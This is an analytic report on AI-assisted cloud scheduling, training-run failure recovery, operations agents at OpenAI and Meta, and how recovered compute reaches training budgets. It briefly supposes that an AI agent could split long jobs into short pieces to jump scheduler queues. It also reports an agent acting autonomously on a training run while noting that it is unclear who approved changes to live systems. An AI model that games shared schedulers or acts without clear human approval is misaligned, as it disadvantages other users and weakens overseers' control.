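Later studies have mostly improved the search. *ContextEvolve* (Su, Zheng and Li, 2026) used separate language-model agents to summarize earlier programs, suggest a direction and choose examples. On five of the Berkeley problems, it outperformed earlier methods by 33.3% and used 29% less text. None of the five involved placing VMs or using spot instances. A better search can't help much once a rule is near the limit. Wu and colleagues got 96.2% with an early DeepSeek coding model and 96.9% with GPT-4, although the share of working programs rose from 59% to 88%.

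### Overfitting to past workloads

A search that tests hundreds of rules on the same records may pick one that suits only those records. Li and colleagues' scheduler had a 10% advantage on the cluster size used in the search, but it was only 1.0–1.7% better than best-fit on four other sizes, from 30 to 200. Most of the gain was therefore specific to the training conditions.

To study the problem directly, Wu and colleagues divided the Huawei records into six periods, evolved a rule for each and tried every rule on all six. The table gives the results as a percentage of the maximum possible.

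| Period used in the search | New rule in that period | Best-fit in that period | New rule over all periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 91.3% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 91.9% |
| 3 | 95.5% | 87.4% | 90.5% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 93.2% | 84.7% |
| 5 | 89.4% | 74.4% | 90.8% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

Each of the six rules matched or beat best-fit in the period it was evolved on, but all six did worse than best-fit's 92.6% over the whole set. An operator who had evolved a rule on the fourth period and kept using it would have lost capacity.

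To fix this, they kept several rules and switched between them. MiCo uses the last 200 requests to choose the rule that suits the current mix of small and large VMs. Choosing at random among the rules gave 93.2%, so most of MiCo's advantage came from matching the rule to the conditions. The researchers also discarded rules that did poorly in too many other periods. This raised the average from 95.4% to 96.9% but removed the rule specialized for the fourth period, where MiCo then scored 92.1%, slightly below best-fit.

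MiCo also had the highest median on request sequences kept out of the search. But these came from the ends of the same six periods, so the test doesn't show how MiCo would handle a kind of demand that none of the periods contained.

In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) propose generating a new rule whenever the workload changes. They worked on caches, which similarly have to choose what to keep without knowing future requests. Each search tested about 500 rules on a single record of past requests, and the winners matched or beat all 14 established methods on that record. On the other records in the collection, individual rules beat all 14 methods in 14% to 64% of cases.

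The researchers conclude that their rules don't overfit to a single record. This conclusion is reasonable for the best rules, since beating 14 rivals at once is a demanding test. But even those rules came second on average to GDSF, an older hand-written method, so an operator who wanted one rule for everything would have done better with GDSF. The case for generating rules depends on replacing them often, and the researchers leave open how to detect when a workload has changed enough to need a new rule.

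Another safeguard is to hide the scoring cases from the language model. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) did this while letting a model run its own experiments on a simple packing problem, again starting from best-fit. The system also withheld printed output and most error details, so that a program could not leak information about those cases. The resulting rules beat OpenEvolve's on both the scoring cases and new ones. The results on new cases rule out memorization, but those cases had the same distribution of item sizes as the old ones, and a scheduler in a real cloud also has to cope with changes in what customers ask for.

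### Faults in the simulator

As with AlphaEvolve's rule, new test data can't reveal a fault in the simulator, and this risk is hard to avoid. Cheng and colleagues say most searches of this kind need one, because a real system's code is often too large for a language model to take in and tests on it can be orders of magnitude slower. They add that building a simulator that is both cheap and faithful is "far from trivial".

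The Huawei simulations check whether a VM's CPU and memory fit on a server but ignore the effects of crowding, so a rule that packs VMs tightly gets full credit for each one it places, even if they all run slowly. The records are also limited, because customers might have sent different requests if the old scheduler had placed or refused their VMs differently.

Ayala-Romero, Garcia-Saavedra and Costa-Perez (2026), in *TRACE*, try to reduce the guesswork by using the system's own logs. An ordinary search relies only on the rules' scores. In TRACE, language-model agents also analyze the logs from each test to find out, for example, how fast each server is. The agents can use these findings to build a small forecasting model that the evolved rule uses when placing a task, which combines the two approaches to filling machines.

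In a simulated cloud of 50 different servers, TRACE's best rule lost no tasks and had an average delay of 0.44 milliseconds. The best rules from four other evolutionary methods all lost some tasks. Many of those rules had evolved into arbitrary arithmetic that spread tasks without regard to the servers' speeds. But the researchers invented this cloud, and its rules had no information about the length of each server's queue, which a real scheduler usually has. Their second test, on the processors that run a 5G network, used measurements from real equipment. TRACE's rule lost no tasks in that test and used 65% less energy than the industry's standard policy. Logs from a real system could help correct a simulator's assumptions, but the study did not test whether a rule that did well in simulation would do equally well on live machines.

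That step is still missing outside Google. Li and colleagues and Wu and colleagues tested their schedulers only in simulation, and the Berkeley case studies are research experiments rather than deployments. Ayala-Romero and colleagues write that production schedulers remain mostly hand-written, with AlphaEvolve's as the exception they mention. The work elsewhere makes Google's claim more plausible by showing that the same method can find better packing rules from other data with other language models, but it can't confirm that such a rule delivers 0.7% on real machines.

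## Keeping AI accelerators at productive work

A scheduler such as Borg mostly places tasks that each fit on one machine, so a broken server stops only the tasks running on it. Training a large AI model is different because thousands of accelerators work on the same job and exchange results at every step.

A job that runs across many chips can't start until all of them are free and linked in the right arrangement. Four separate clusters with 1,000 idle chips each cannot run a job that needs 4,000 connected chips. Once the job is running, the failure of one chip, cable or server can halt all of it. If one of 10,000 chips drops to 80% of its normal speed, the others wait for it at each step and the whole job slows to about 80%. This wastes as much computing as switching off 2,000 chips. Among 10,000 servers doing unrelated work, the same slowdown in one server would waste only a fifth of that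 server's capacity.

Engineers limit the work lost to failures by saving checkpoints, copies of the model's state from which training can resume. After a failure, the job restarts from its last checkpoint and repeats the work done since then.

### Google's ML Productivity Goodput

Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, describe how Google measures these losses across the TPUs it uses for its own work. Their measure, ML Productivity Goodput, is a product of three shares:

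**ML Productivity Goodput = scheduling goodput × runtime goodput × program goodput**

| Factor | Definition | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling goodput | Chip time in which jobs have all their chips at once ÷ total chip time in the fleet | Idle chips, and jobs that hold some of their chips while waiting for the rest |
| Runtime goodput | Chip time whose progress reaches a checkpoint ÷ chip time in which jobs have all their chips | Slow startup, waiting for data, pauses to save, and work lost in failures |
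| Program goodput | Time the calculation would take at the chips' peak speed ÷ time it actually takes | Inefficient code, and time spent moving data between chips |

If the three shares were 95%, 90% and 50%, for example, the fleet would deliver about 43% of its theoretical output.

Google's scheduling goodput is a stricter measure than the usual one, which is how many chips are assigned to jobs. A job that holds 900 chips while it waits for another 100 counts as using 900 chips by the usual measure and none by scheduling goodput.

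Scheduling goodput and most of runtime goodput depend on operations, while program goodput depends mainly on compilers and model code. The division isn't exact, because a chip that overheats and slows down lowers program goodput even when the code is fine. The factors also affect one another. If engineers speed up the code but the chips still have to wait for data, program goodput rises, runtime goodput falls, and the job finishes no sooner.

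Google's scheduling goodput was above 95% for jobs of every size, so better placement could add at most about 5% to the output of its TPUs. Goodput was highest for the largest and smallest jobs because the scheduler tends to evict medium-sized ones. It avoids evicting very large jobs because restarting them uses a lot of chip time, and very small jobs usually finish before it needs their chips. Wongpanich and colleagues don't explain how they divided the fleet's capacity among the job sizes, so the 95% may leave out chips that no job was using.

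Google keeps its absolute figures for the other two factors private, but the paper gives one example of the gains possible from better code. A technique that moves data between chips while they calculate raised throughput by up to 38%, and a language model with 500 billion parameters reached 72% of peak speed on 1,024 TPUs.

### Interruptions in large training runs

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a training job on about 16,000 GPUs stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of these stops. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and engineers attributed roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The job still spent over 90% of the time on useful training, so it lost less than 130 hours in total, or under 17 minutes per stop on average.

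*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a productive share of up to 97% for a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs. A system called ByteRobust detected and handled the failures. ByteDance's run had fewer problems than Meta's, so its higher share doesn't necessarily mean that it recovered faster. The paper lists 175 incidents, about one every 12 hours. If they took up 3% of the run's time, each took about 22 minutes on average, slightly more than at Meta. This comparison is rough, since the list may omit some incidents and the two companies may count lost time differently.

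Hardware faults cause only some of the interruptions to training. Across all of ByteDance's language-model training over three months, about 17% of some 55,000 incidents were restarts by engineers who wanted to change the code or data. In jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, faulty user code caused 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses in one month. A system that checks only for broken machines would misdiagnose such incidents.

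Interruptions become more frequent as clusters grow. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in which each network link fails on average once in five years. At that rate, some link would fail about every 26 minutes (five years divided by 100,000). But real failure rates per chip vary a lot. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta figures of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for Llama 3. At the smaller job's failure rate per chip, the Llama 3 job, which was 16 times as large, would have failed about every half hour.

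The productive share also doesn't count slowdowns as lost time, because a job running at two-thirds of its normal speed still counts as training. *TrainMover* cites an average slowdown of about 35% from competing programs and network problems, and *MCCL* cites an average duration of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by network congestion. A job slowed by 35% for 72 minutes would lose about 25 minutes of work, more than the average stop in Meta's run. This is only a rough estimate, because the two averages come from different studies.

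A chip can also make arithmetic errors without reporting a fault, which engineers call silent data corruption. Because the chips combine their results, one faulty chip can corrupt the whole model's next update. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six interruptions that Meta attributed to silent data corruption during the 54 days, and Google's estimate that it occurred every week or two while training Gemini. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of testing to find the machines responsible.

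### The value of faster recovery

Suppose a run fails every three hours and loses 20 minutes each time. It loses 20 of every 180 minutes, or 11%. Cutting the loss to 10 minutes raises productive time from 160 to 170 minutes, a gain of about 6%. In general:

**Productive share = 1 − time lost per failure ÷ time between failures**

The 20 minutes might include one minute to notice the failure, four to find the faulty machine, five to restart and ten to repeat lost work. A job that saves a checkpoint every 20 minutes loses ten minutes of work per failure on average. These numbers are illustrative, though ByteDance took about one minute to notice a failure with a clear error message and 2–15 minutes to locate its cause.

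| Change | Lost per failure | Productive share | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 min | 88.9% | – |
| Noticing and locating take 1 minute instead of 5 | 16 min | 91.1% | 2.5% |
| Checkpoints are so frequent that almost no work is lost | 10 min | 94.4% | 6.3% |
| Both | 6 min | 96.7% | 8.8% |
| Failures cost nothing | 0 min | 100% | 12.5% |

Better checkpointing is worth more than twice as much as faster diagnosis here, and it requires no machine learning. But saving a checkpoint can itself take time, which *MoFa* (2025) counts as lost along with startup and repairs. If saving pauses the job for *s*, the interval between checkpoints is *I* and the time between failures is *F*, saving and repeated work together cost about:

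**Share lost = s ÷ I + I ÷ 2F**

A training run loses the least time when the interval between checkpoints, *I*, is √(2sF), where *s* is the pause for each checkpoint and *F* is the average time between failures. In one of ByteDance's tests on 16,384 GPUs, a standard method paused the job for 13 seconds per checkpoint. With a failure every three hours, saving every 30 minutes would lose 9.1% of the run. The best interval would be about 9 minutes, with a loss of 4.9%. ByteRobust reduced the pause to 0.02 seconds by copying the model's state into the memory of the same machine and a backup machine while the network was otherwise idle. It could then save after every step and lose less than 1% of training speed.

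Other engineering work shortens the restart. *BootSeer* (2025) lists the steps a job goes through before training, including waiting for the scheduler, getting its machines, loading the software and setting up each machine. ByteRobust skips most of these steps by keeping a few prepared machines on standby and leaving healthy ones as they are. With ByteRobust, a job on 16,384 GPUs resumed in 65 seconds instead of 768 when engineers changed its code.

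Easier restarts also let engineers install better code during a run. By the end of ByteDance's three-month run, new code had made training 1.25 times as fast as at the start. In a one-month run of another model, training became 1.58 times as fast. Recovering the 3% of time still being lost would have added only about 3% to training output.

*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes how developers training a model with 123 billion parameters saved checkpoints more often than in a previous run and also saved progress before deliberately stopping a job. The new run lost less work to restarts.

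### Detecting, diagnosing and predicting failures

Machine learning can help with the rest of the process by finding faulty machines sooner or avoiding them. The gain depends on how much simpler methods already achieve, and ByteRobust shows that these methods can achieve a lot.

The monitoring software that Wan and colleagues describe checks temperatures, network connections and error records every few seconds against fixed thresholds. It detects a lost GPU in 10 seconds, whereas the training software's default timeout takes about 10 minutes. In 19 jobs that each used at least 9,600 GPUs, removing a machine that these checks had identified resolved about 33% of failures, retrying resolved 23%, and undoing a recent code change resolved 9%. Wan and colleagues conclude that "simple approaches address most incidents".

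About 10% of ByteDance's incidents were hangs, in which a job stops making progress but reports no error. Older systems can take 30 minutes or more to notice a hang, and ByteDance engineers spent over an hour and a half diagnosing one by hand. If one failure in ten takes two hours to notice and locate and the others take five minutes each, the two-hour failures account for nearly three-quarters of the total time.

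To diagnose a hang, ByteRobust collects a stack trace, which records the functions a process is executing, from every training process. Healthy processes usually have identical traces, so the software groups matching traces and treats the largest groups as healthy. It then looks for a set of machines that share a part of the model and run the unusual processes, and removes the whole set. When a job is slow rather than stuck, it repeats the comparison every 10 seconds and, after five rounds, removes the set with the most unusual traces.

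This method resolved 24 of the 300 incidents that the researchers list for their two main runs. Although they call it data-driven, it matches text and uses no trained model. It also deliberately removes healthy machines along with faulty ones. In the 9,600-GPU job, a set had eight machines, of which typically only one or two were faulty. Removing six or seven good machines out of 1,200 wastes little compute compared with leaving the other machines idle during a longer search.

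For the hardest faults, such as silent data corruption, ByteRobust reruns a smaller version of the job on groups of machines. Suppose machine 13 is faulty in a cluster of 24, numbered 0 to 23. The software divides the machines into six groups of four, and the group with machines 12–15 fails. It then divides them differently, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both groups. Just 1.23% of failures in the large jobs needed this test, but better ways to detect corruption would still be useful because Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of such faults at ByteDance.

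Language models can help read the logs. Wan and colleagues describe an earlier system, by Hu and colleagues, that uses a language-model agent and hand-written rules to diagnose failures after a job stops. They object that the system relies on logs and ignores what the processes are doing at the time. This is a serious limitation for a hung job, which may write nothing to its log, but matters less for a crash that produces a long and confusing error message.

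Researchers have also built models to predict failures. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a study that built such models from 11 months of records covering over 150 million GPU hours. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) looked for warning signs in 55 days of monitoring data from a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs. Operators there had repeatedly excluded some machines from jobs, which suggests that a machine's history could help predict failures even without a complex model.

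A correct prediction lets a job save its progress and switch to a replacement machine before the failure happens. If a planned swap takes 5 minutes and an unexpected failure loses 20, each correct warning saves 15 minutes and each false alarm wastes 5, so a predictor with more than three false alarms for every correct warning would lose time overall. With a failure every three hours, a predictor that caught half of them and raised no false alarms would increase productive time by about 4.7%. Faster checkpoints would reduce this gain. If they let the job save its work after every step, an unexpected failure would take only 10 minutes in this example, and the gain would fall to about 1.5%.

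Predictions can also guide where jobs are placed. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* cites research in which placing training jobs on more reliable machines reduced the effect of hardware failures. AlphaEvolve's rule had a different purpose, which was to pack CPU and memory tightly. ByteRobust uses a simple forecast, based on each machine's past failure rate, to decide how many spare machines to prepare so that there are enough 99% of the time. For 1,024 machines, the number was four.

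### Language-model agents at OpenAI

Language-model agents can run commands, examine the results and edit code, so they can do some of the work of an operations engineer. OpenAI has described several uses of its coding agent, Codex, and the models that power it, most of them in inference (also called serving) rather than training.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) described the model as "dynamically scaling GPU clusters" to handle surges in traffic during its launch. A serving cluster needs more GPUs when demand rises and can release them when demand falls. The announcement doesn't quantify the benefit or say whether the model changed the number of GPUs itself or engineers approved each change. Researchers also used Codex to monitor and debug the model's training run, but OpenAI doesn't say how much training time this saved.

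OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) gives the clearest account of a rule written by an agent. The company's software had been splitting the requests on each accelerator into a fixed number of pieces to share the work among that accelerator's cores, but a fixed number doesn't suit every mixture of long and short requests. Codex analyzed several weeks of traffic and wrote new rules for dividing and balancing the work, which OpenAI says increased the speed of generating text by over 20%. OpenAI calls this load balancing, but it happens inside each accelerator, so in Google's terms it improves program goodput rather than scheduling.

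OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 2026) also describes cluster-level work. The company distributes requests among copies of a model according to request length, current load and other factors. GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model at the time, analyzed traffic, looked for imbalances that people had missed, tested new ways to route requests and adjusted the routing rules. OpenAI writes that load balancing "dramatically" lowered its costs but gives no number.

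The post does give numbers for two other projects. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the low-level GPU code that runs the model's calculations, and OpenAI credits this and related improvements with a 20% cut in serving costs. The same budget could serve 25% more requests of the same kind. The model also improved a small draft model that predicts the next few words for the main model to check, which made text generation over 15% more efficient. These gains come from code and model design, so they are not evidence that an agent runs a cluster 15% or 20% better than people do.

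The draft model's training is the closest example of an agent operating a training run. GPT-5.6 Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments, then started the training, monitored it and stepped in on its own when hardware failed or training became unstable. OpenAI doesn't report how many GPUs the run used, how many failures the agent handled or how long that took. A draft model is much smaller than the model it assists, so this is weak evidence about whether an agent could manage a run on tens of thousands of chips.

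OpenAI also does not explain in any of the three posts who decided that a change was safe to use on live systems. It presents the routing work as help for its staff and the rewriting of GPU code as autonomous, and it mentions tools for checking that code. All the figures are OpenAI's own, from announcements that promote its models, and they lack the details an outsider would need to check them.

### Efficiency agents at Meta

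*Capacity Efficiency at Meta* (Meta, 2026) explains more clearly what people approve. Meta uses AI agents to fix code that wastes computing power. Software called FBDetect compares performance over time and finds thousands of slowdowns a week, some as small as 0.005%. Mostly conventional methods then trace each slowdown to a recent change. An AI agent reads the affected code, looks up advice that experienced engineers have written for similar cases, drafts a fix and sends it to the person who made the original change for review.

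Other agents implement suggested improvements to existing code. An engineer chooses a suggestion and requests a draft. The agent writes and checks the change, which the engineer can then apply with one click. In both cases, the agent works out how to fix the problem, and a person decides whether to accept the fix.

Meta reports that its efficiency program has recovered hundreds of megawatts, more than the 150 MW supply of its GB200 site. In one place the company credits the agents with this saving, but elsewhere it says only that they contribute to it. The agents' share can't be worked out from the total, because the program existed before them and Meta gives neither a separate figure for them nor the period in which it made the savings.

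Meta also says that agents can reduce about 10 hours of investigation to 30 minutes. This mainly saves engineers' time, but it can also save energy. If a bad change wastes 1 MW until it is fixed, fixing it 9.5 hours earlier saves 9.5 MWh. The larger benefit may come from fixing problems that engineers would never have had time to fix. Meta says its engineers previously ignored some slowdowns or removed the change that caused them.

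Most of the recovered capacity is probably on general-purpose servers, which cannot replace GPUs in a training run. Meta's examples include recording fewer log entries and storing a function's results so that a CPU doesn't have to recalculate them. The saved power could help AI training indirectly if it reached a site with accelerators ready to use it.

### Agents as users of a cluster

Coding agents also increase the demand on the clusters they could help run. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) studied a Harvard cluster with about 2,000 GPUs for nearly four weeks. People who used coding agents made up 19.5% of observed users but accounted for 42.7% of GPU hours and 55.8% of submitted jobs.

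Agents canceled 10.3% of their jobs, compared with 2.3% for people working without them. They often started a job to test a program, read the first results, canceled the job and tried again. This can waste GPU time, but it can also save GPU time by ending a bad experiment early. Agents also checked on their jobs more often, sending the scheduler 1.7 times as many requests per job. Zheng and colleagues caution that people who use agents may differ from other users in other ways, so the agents may not have caused all of the difference.

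## How recovered capacity reaches training budgets

When Google recovers 0.7% of its fleet's capacity, the computing it uses to train AI models could grow by more than 0.7%, by less, or not at all. The recovered capacity adds to training only if it is a kind that training can use and enough of it is free in the same place at the same time. The company doing the training also has to control that capacity and prefer training to other uses for it.

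A training budget is the computing a company uses to develop its models. It covers the final run that produces a model for release and the many smaller experiments researchers use to decide how to set up that run. No public document appears to show recovered capacity going to either. The closest evidence is in the white paper *AlphaEvolve*, which links faster matrix multiplication code to a 1% cut in Gemini's training time but gives no such figure for the scheduling rule.

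### Ordinary servers and accelerators

AlphaEvolve's rule scores only CPU and memory, so it does not directly add capacity for the main arithmetic of training, which runs on accelerators. But training also needs ordinary servers to prepare data and run many of the tests that engineers use to evaluate a model. These servers also host sandboxes, isolated environments where a model learning to act as an agent can run programs without damaging anything else.

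Extra CPU capacity speeds up training only if accelerators are waiting for work that CPUs do, such as preparing data. If the accelerators take 1 second for each training step and the servers prepare the next batch of data in 0.9 seconds, adding servers does not speed up training. If the servers take 1.05 seconds, the accelerators sit idle for nearly 5% of the time, and 5% more CPU capacity would remove the wait. The extra servers don't have to be near the accelerators, because engineers can prepare much of the data in advance and store it.

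Training an AI agent may take more CPU time than older kinds of training. On the Harvard cluster that Zheng and colleagues studied, users of coding agents accounted for 29.1% of CPU core-hours and 42.7% of GPU hours. The agents issued a median of 3.5 commands a minute, about 21 times the human rate. Many of these commands edited files, compiled code or installed software, which seldom needs a GPU. But these agents were already trained and were helping scientists, and their users used more GPU time per CPU core-hour than other people did. The data therefore don't show that CPUs limit AI training.

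The scheduling rule could also help training indirectly by leaving more power for accelerators. As an illustration, if ordinary servers account for half of the 4.8 GW that Google's data centers use on average, and better packing lets Google install 0.7% fewer of them, that would free about 17 MW, or 15 MW after cooling and other overhead. At Meta's power budget per rack, 15 MW could run roughly 11,000 GB200 chips. The real number would be lower, because the jobs those servers would have run would still use power on other machines. Google would also need the chips, and it has not said that the rule led it to buy fewer servers.

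Other improvements are easier to use for training. Power oversubscription and better cooling free up electricity, which can run any machine the operator has ready. Higher goodput directly provides more accelerator time.

### Scattered chips and large runs

In a fleet of 10,000 accelerators, a 0.7% gain equals 70 chips. If those chips are spread over several buildings, they can run 70 one-chip experiments or process users' requests, but they can't easily join a large training run, which needs connected chips. Chips that are free for only ten minutes are also of little use to a run that lasts for weeks.

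Plenty of research work fits into short gaps. Zheng and colleagues found that 32.7% of agents' jobs finished within a minute, compared with 9.3% of people's jobs. Agents often use short jobs as trials, and long queues for trials delay the work that depends on them. If a researcher needs ten trials in a row, for example, cutting the wait for a GPU from 15 minutes to 5 for each trial saves 100 minutes, even though the trials use very little computing. A small amount of scattered capacity can therefore save researchers a lot of time. But if short jobs get priority, an agent could split a long job into five-minute pieces to get ahead of other users.

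A scheduler can sometimes free a connected block of chips for training by moving other work to scattered idle chips. For example, if 1,000 connected chips are serving users and 1,000 scattered chips are idle, moving the serving work frees all 1,000 connected chips. This works only if each model being served fits on one chip or a few neighboring ones.

Goodput gains don't have this problem because they come from chips that are already connected. If the productive share of a 10,000-chip run rises from 90% to 95%, the run gets 5.6% more done.

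Scattered capacity is thus more likely to reach experiments than a final run, and Google's experiments have sometimes been short of computing capacity. Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026) that Google keeps a pool of computing for individual researchers, but that less is available while the company trains large models. In 2024, a large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and some people abandoned their work.

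Google does not appear to have published how it divides its research computing between experiments and final training runs. The division matters because the same recovered capacity is a larger percentage increase for a smaller share of the fleet. For example, if experiments use 15% of a fleet and final runs use 5%, giving experiments a recovered 0.7% of the fleet would increase their computing by 4.7%. Giving it to final runs instead would increase their computing by 14%, but only if the recovered chips could work together on one run.

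### Owners and tenants

Many AI developers rent their accelerators from cloud companies, which keep the gains from better cooling and packing because they run those systems. If a cloud company makes room for 1.6% more accelerators by improving its cooling, a developer that rents 10,000 accelerators still has 10,000. The developer benefits only if the cloud company lowers its prices or offers it some of the new accelerators.

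A tenant keeps most of the gain from better goodput. If the laboratory raises its productive share from 90% to 95%, its 10,000 chips do as much training as about 10,560 would have done before, for the same rent. It may need the owner's help, since the owner usually has to repair or replace faulty machines.

Ren and colleagues write that in a colocation data center, where tenants own the servers, power infrastructure can often account for more than half of the total cost over 15 to 20 years. An operator who frees some of this power capacity can lease it to someone else. Existing tenants may save on electricity if their contracts pass on cooling costs, but a tenant who has leased a fixed amount of power for servers gets no extra computing.

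Google owns data centers, develops AI and increasingly rents capacity from others. La Gazette France's *La publicité ralentit chez Google* reports that the company has decided to rent capacity from suppliers to serve its customers, after previously relying on its own facilities. However, Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in March that it already leased some data centers, according to a transcript published by Alphabet (2026). Mint's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says company is giving up short-term cloud revenue* reports that Google also leased some short-term computing capacity last year.

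Google may not be able to use its own scheduler or cooling controllers on rented capacity. If a tenth of its computing were rented and the scheduling rule did not apply there, the 0.7% gain on its own machines would be 0.63% of all the computing it uses.

Google also sells TPUs for use outside its fleet. These sales have become a meaningful part of the Cloud business, according to Cai and Sriram's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Buyers keep any capacity they gain by running the chips more efficiently.

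### How Google divides its computing

On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* in February 2026, Ashkenazi said that just over half of the company's machine-learning compute in 2026 would go to Cloud. The rest covers Google DeepMind's model development, Search, advertising, YouTube, the Gemini app and projects such as Waymo's self-driving cars. Google's own training therefore gets less than half, probably much less, but Alphabet gives no figure.

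Capacity that goes to Google Cloud may still train a frontier model. Google has agreed to supply TPUs to Anthropic and Meta, for example, which both develop large models. A recovered TPU could therefore add to another company's training budget without adding to Google's.

Ashkenazi's figure covers all of Google's machine-learning compute, including existing capacity. The effect of an efficiency gain depends on who gets the next available unit of compute, and the evidence about that is mixed. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says that DeepMind's needs come first. In the interview that Mint covers, he said Cloud was giving up short-term revenue because of "compute trade-offs to support frontier AI development". He did not say how much, according to Outlook India's *Google Cloud Is "Forgoing" Revenue For AI Research, Says Sundar Pichai*. In July he told analysts that Google had started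 training Gemini 4 and was using a significant part of its computing for it, according to Investor.bg's *Целта на Alphabet за разходи за 205 млрд. долара подхрани опасенията*.

Current and former employees told the Los Angeles Times that Google's researchers sometimes feel they are losing computing power to paying customers. Dai wanted to improve how AI models understand images, but concluded he could not get enough computing power for the project at Google and left to found a startup. Most of the people the article names have left Google, and several now run their own companies, so they may not be typical. But their accounts are compatible with Pichai's, because Google can give the main Gemini projects plenty of computing power while more speculative research gets too little.

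If DeepMind's most important projects already get all the compute they ask for, giving them priority doesn't mean they get the next unit of recovered capacity. That unit might go to a Cloud customer, and Google's training budget would stay the same. DeepMind would gain more if its researchers were also waiting for chips, as Dai's account suggests.

The way a company allocates computing also affects who benefits from extra capacity. Researchers at Google Brain, which merged with DeepMind in 2023, used to receive credits to spend on chips in an internal market where prices rose and fell with demand. Extra capacity in such a market would lower the price, and individual researchers could decide how to use that capacity. When managers set the priorities, it goes to the projects they favor. Dai says that researchers who want more computing now often choose short-term questions whose answers might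 improve the next version of Gemini.

Google can move recovered TPU time to training. Ashkenazi said in March that Alphabet mainly uses TPUs for its own work, moves capacity to where it is needed and often reviews the allocation.

But Cloud will compete for that capacity to fulfill its contracts. Cai and Sriram report that customers had committed to $561 billion of future Cloud business by the end of September 2026, and that Alphabet expects to record more than 55% of it as revenue within two years. That would average about $39 billion a quarter from existing contracts alone, compared with total Cloud revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

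### Calculating the increase in a training budget

These conditions fit into a short formula:

**Relative increase in the training budget = g × f × a ÷ t**

Suppose optimization recovers capacity equal to a share *g* of the fleet's total. Training can use a share *f* of that gain, and the owner gives training a share *a* of the usable part. Training then gains *gfa* of the fleet's capacity. If it already used a share *t* of the fleet, its own capacity grows by a fraction *gfa*/*t*.

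The table uses Google's 0.7% for *g*. The other values are illustrative.

| Case | f | a | t | Increase in training budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner divides the gain in proportion to present use | 100% | 20% | 20% | 0.7% |
| Owner gives half of the gain to training | 100% | 50% | 20% | 1.75% |
| Owner gives all of the gain to training | 100% | 100% | 20% | 3.5% |
| Training gets all it can use, but that is only a tenth | 10% | 100% | 20% | 0.35% |
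| Cloud customers get the whole gain | 100% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Training can't use any of the gain | 0% | – | 20% | 0% |

If training can use all of the recovered capacity, dividing that capacity in proportion to current shares raises the training budget by 0.7%, whatever training's current share is. The training budget grows faster than the fleet only when training's share of the recovered capacity (*f* × *a*) is greater than its current share of the fleet (*t*).

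The 3.5% increase in training compute depends mostly on how Google sets its priorities. Google could get the same increase at any time by moving 0.7% of its fleet from other uses to training. A better scheduler lets Google increase training compute without taking capacity away from other users.

The formula also requires *g* and *t* to measure the same resource. Dividing a gain in CPU and memory by training's share of accelerators would be meaningless. For AlphaEvolve's rule and the main arithmetic of training, *f* is probably close to zero.

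For a gain in accelerator time, *f* can be close to 100%. Suppose Google gets 1% more useful work from all its TPUs, and its own training uses 25% of them. The 25% is illustrative, but it fits with Cloud taking just over half. The training budget rises by 1% if every part of the company keeps its own gain, and by 4% if managers give the whole gain to training.

Better failure recovery might improve only training runs. A 1% gain there would equal 0.25% of the TPU fleet, and because that capacity is already assigned to training, the training budget would rise by 1%. Managers could cancel this increase by giving training fewer chips the next time they divide up the fleet.

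### The scarcest input in late 2026

An efficiency gain adds the most computing when it saves the input in shortest supply. For Google, that seems to be either chips or power. In February 2026, Pichai told analysts he expected Alphabet to be short of supply throughout the year, and named power, land and the supply chain as constraints. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reports that shortages of advanced chips and data-center power were still affecting the industry in late October.

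Neither source says whether chips or power are scarcer. Pichai's reference to the supply chain could also include memory, so his remarks don't separate the effect of chips from that of memory. Ardestani and colleagues at Meta put power ahead of chips, but which is scarcer probably varies by site. Where chips are waiting for electricity, saving power on cooling lets an operator switch more of them on. Where electricity is available but the chips haven't arrived, improving goodput is more useful. Alphabet tries to have both ready at about the same time. Ashkenazi said in March that the company doesn't want chips sitting in a warehouse for months while workers finish a data center.

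Recovered capacity is more valuable because new capacity takes years to build. Pichai said that Google's present computing power reflects decisions he made in 2024, according to Mint, and that it would be "incredibly difficult" to accommodate a customer who wants capacity in 2027. Google was already short of capacity in November 2025, when Amin Vahdat, who ran AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, told employees that the company had to double its capacity every six months, according to Techzine's *Internal pressure at Google*. Pichai said at the same meeting that Cloud would have earned more with more computing power.

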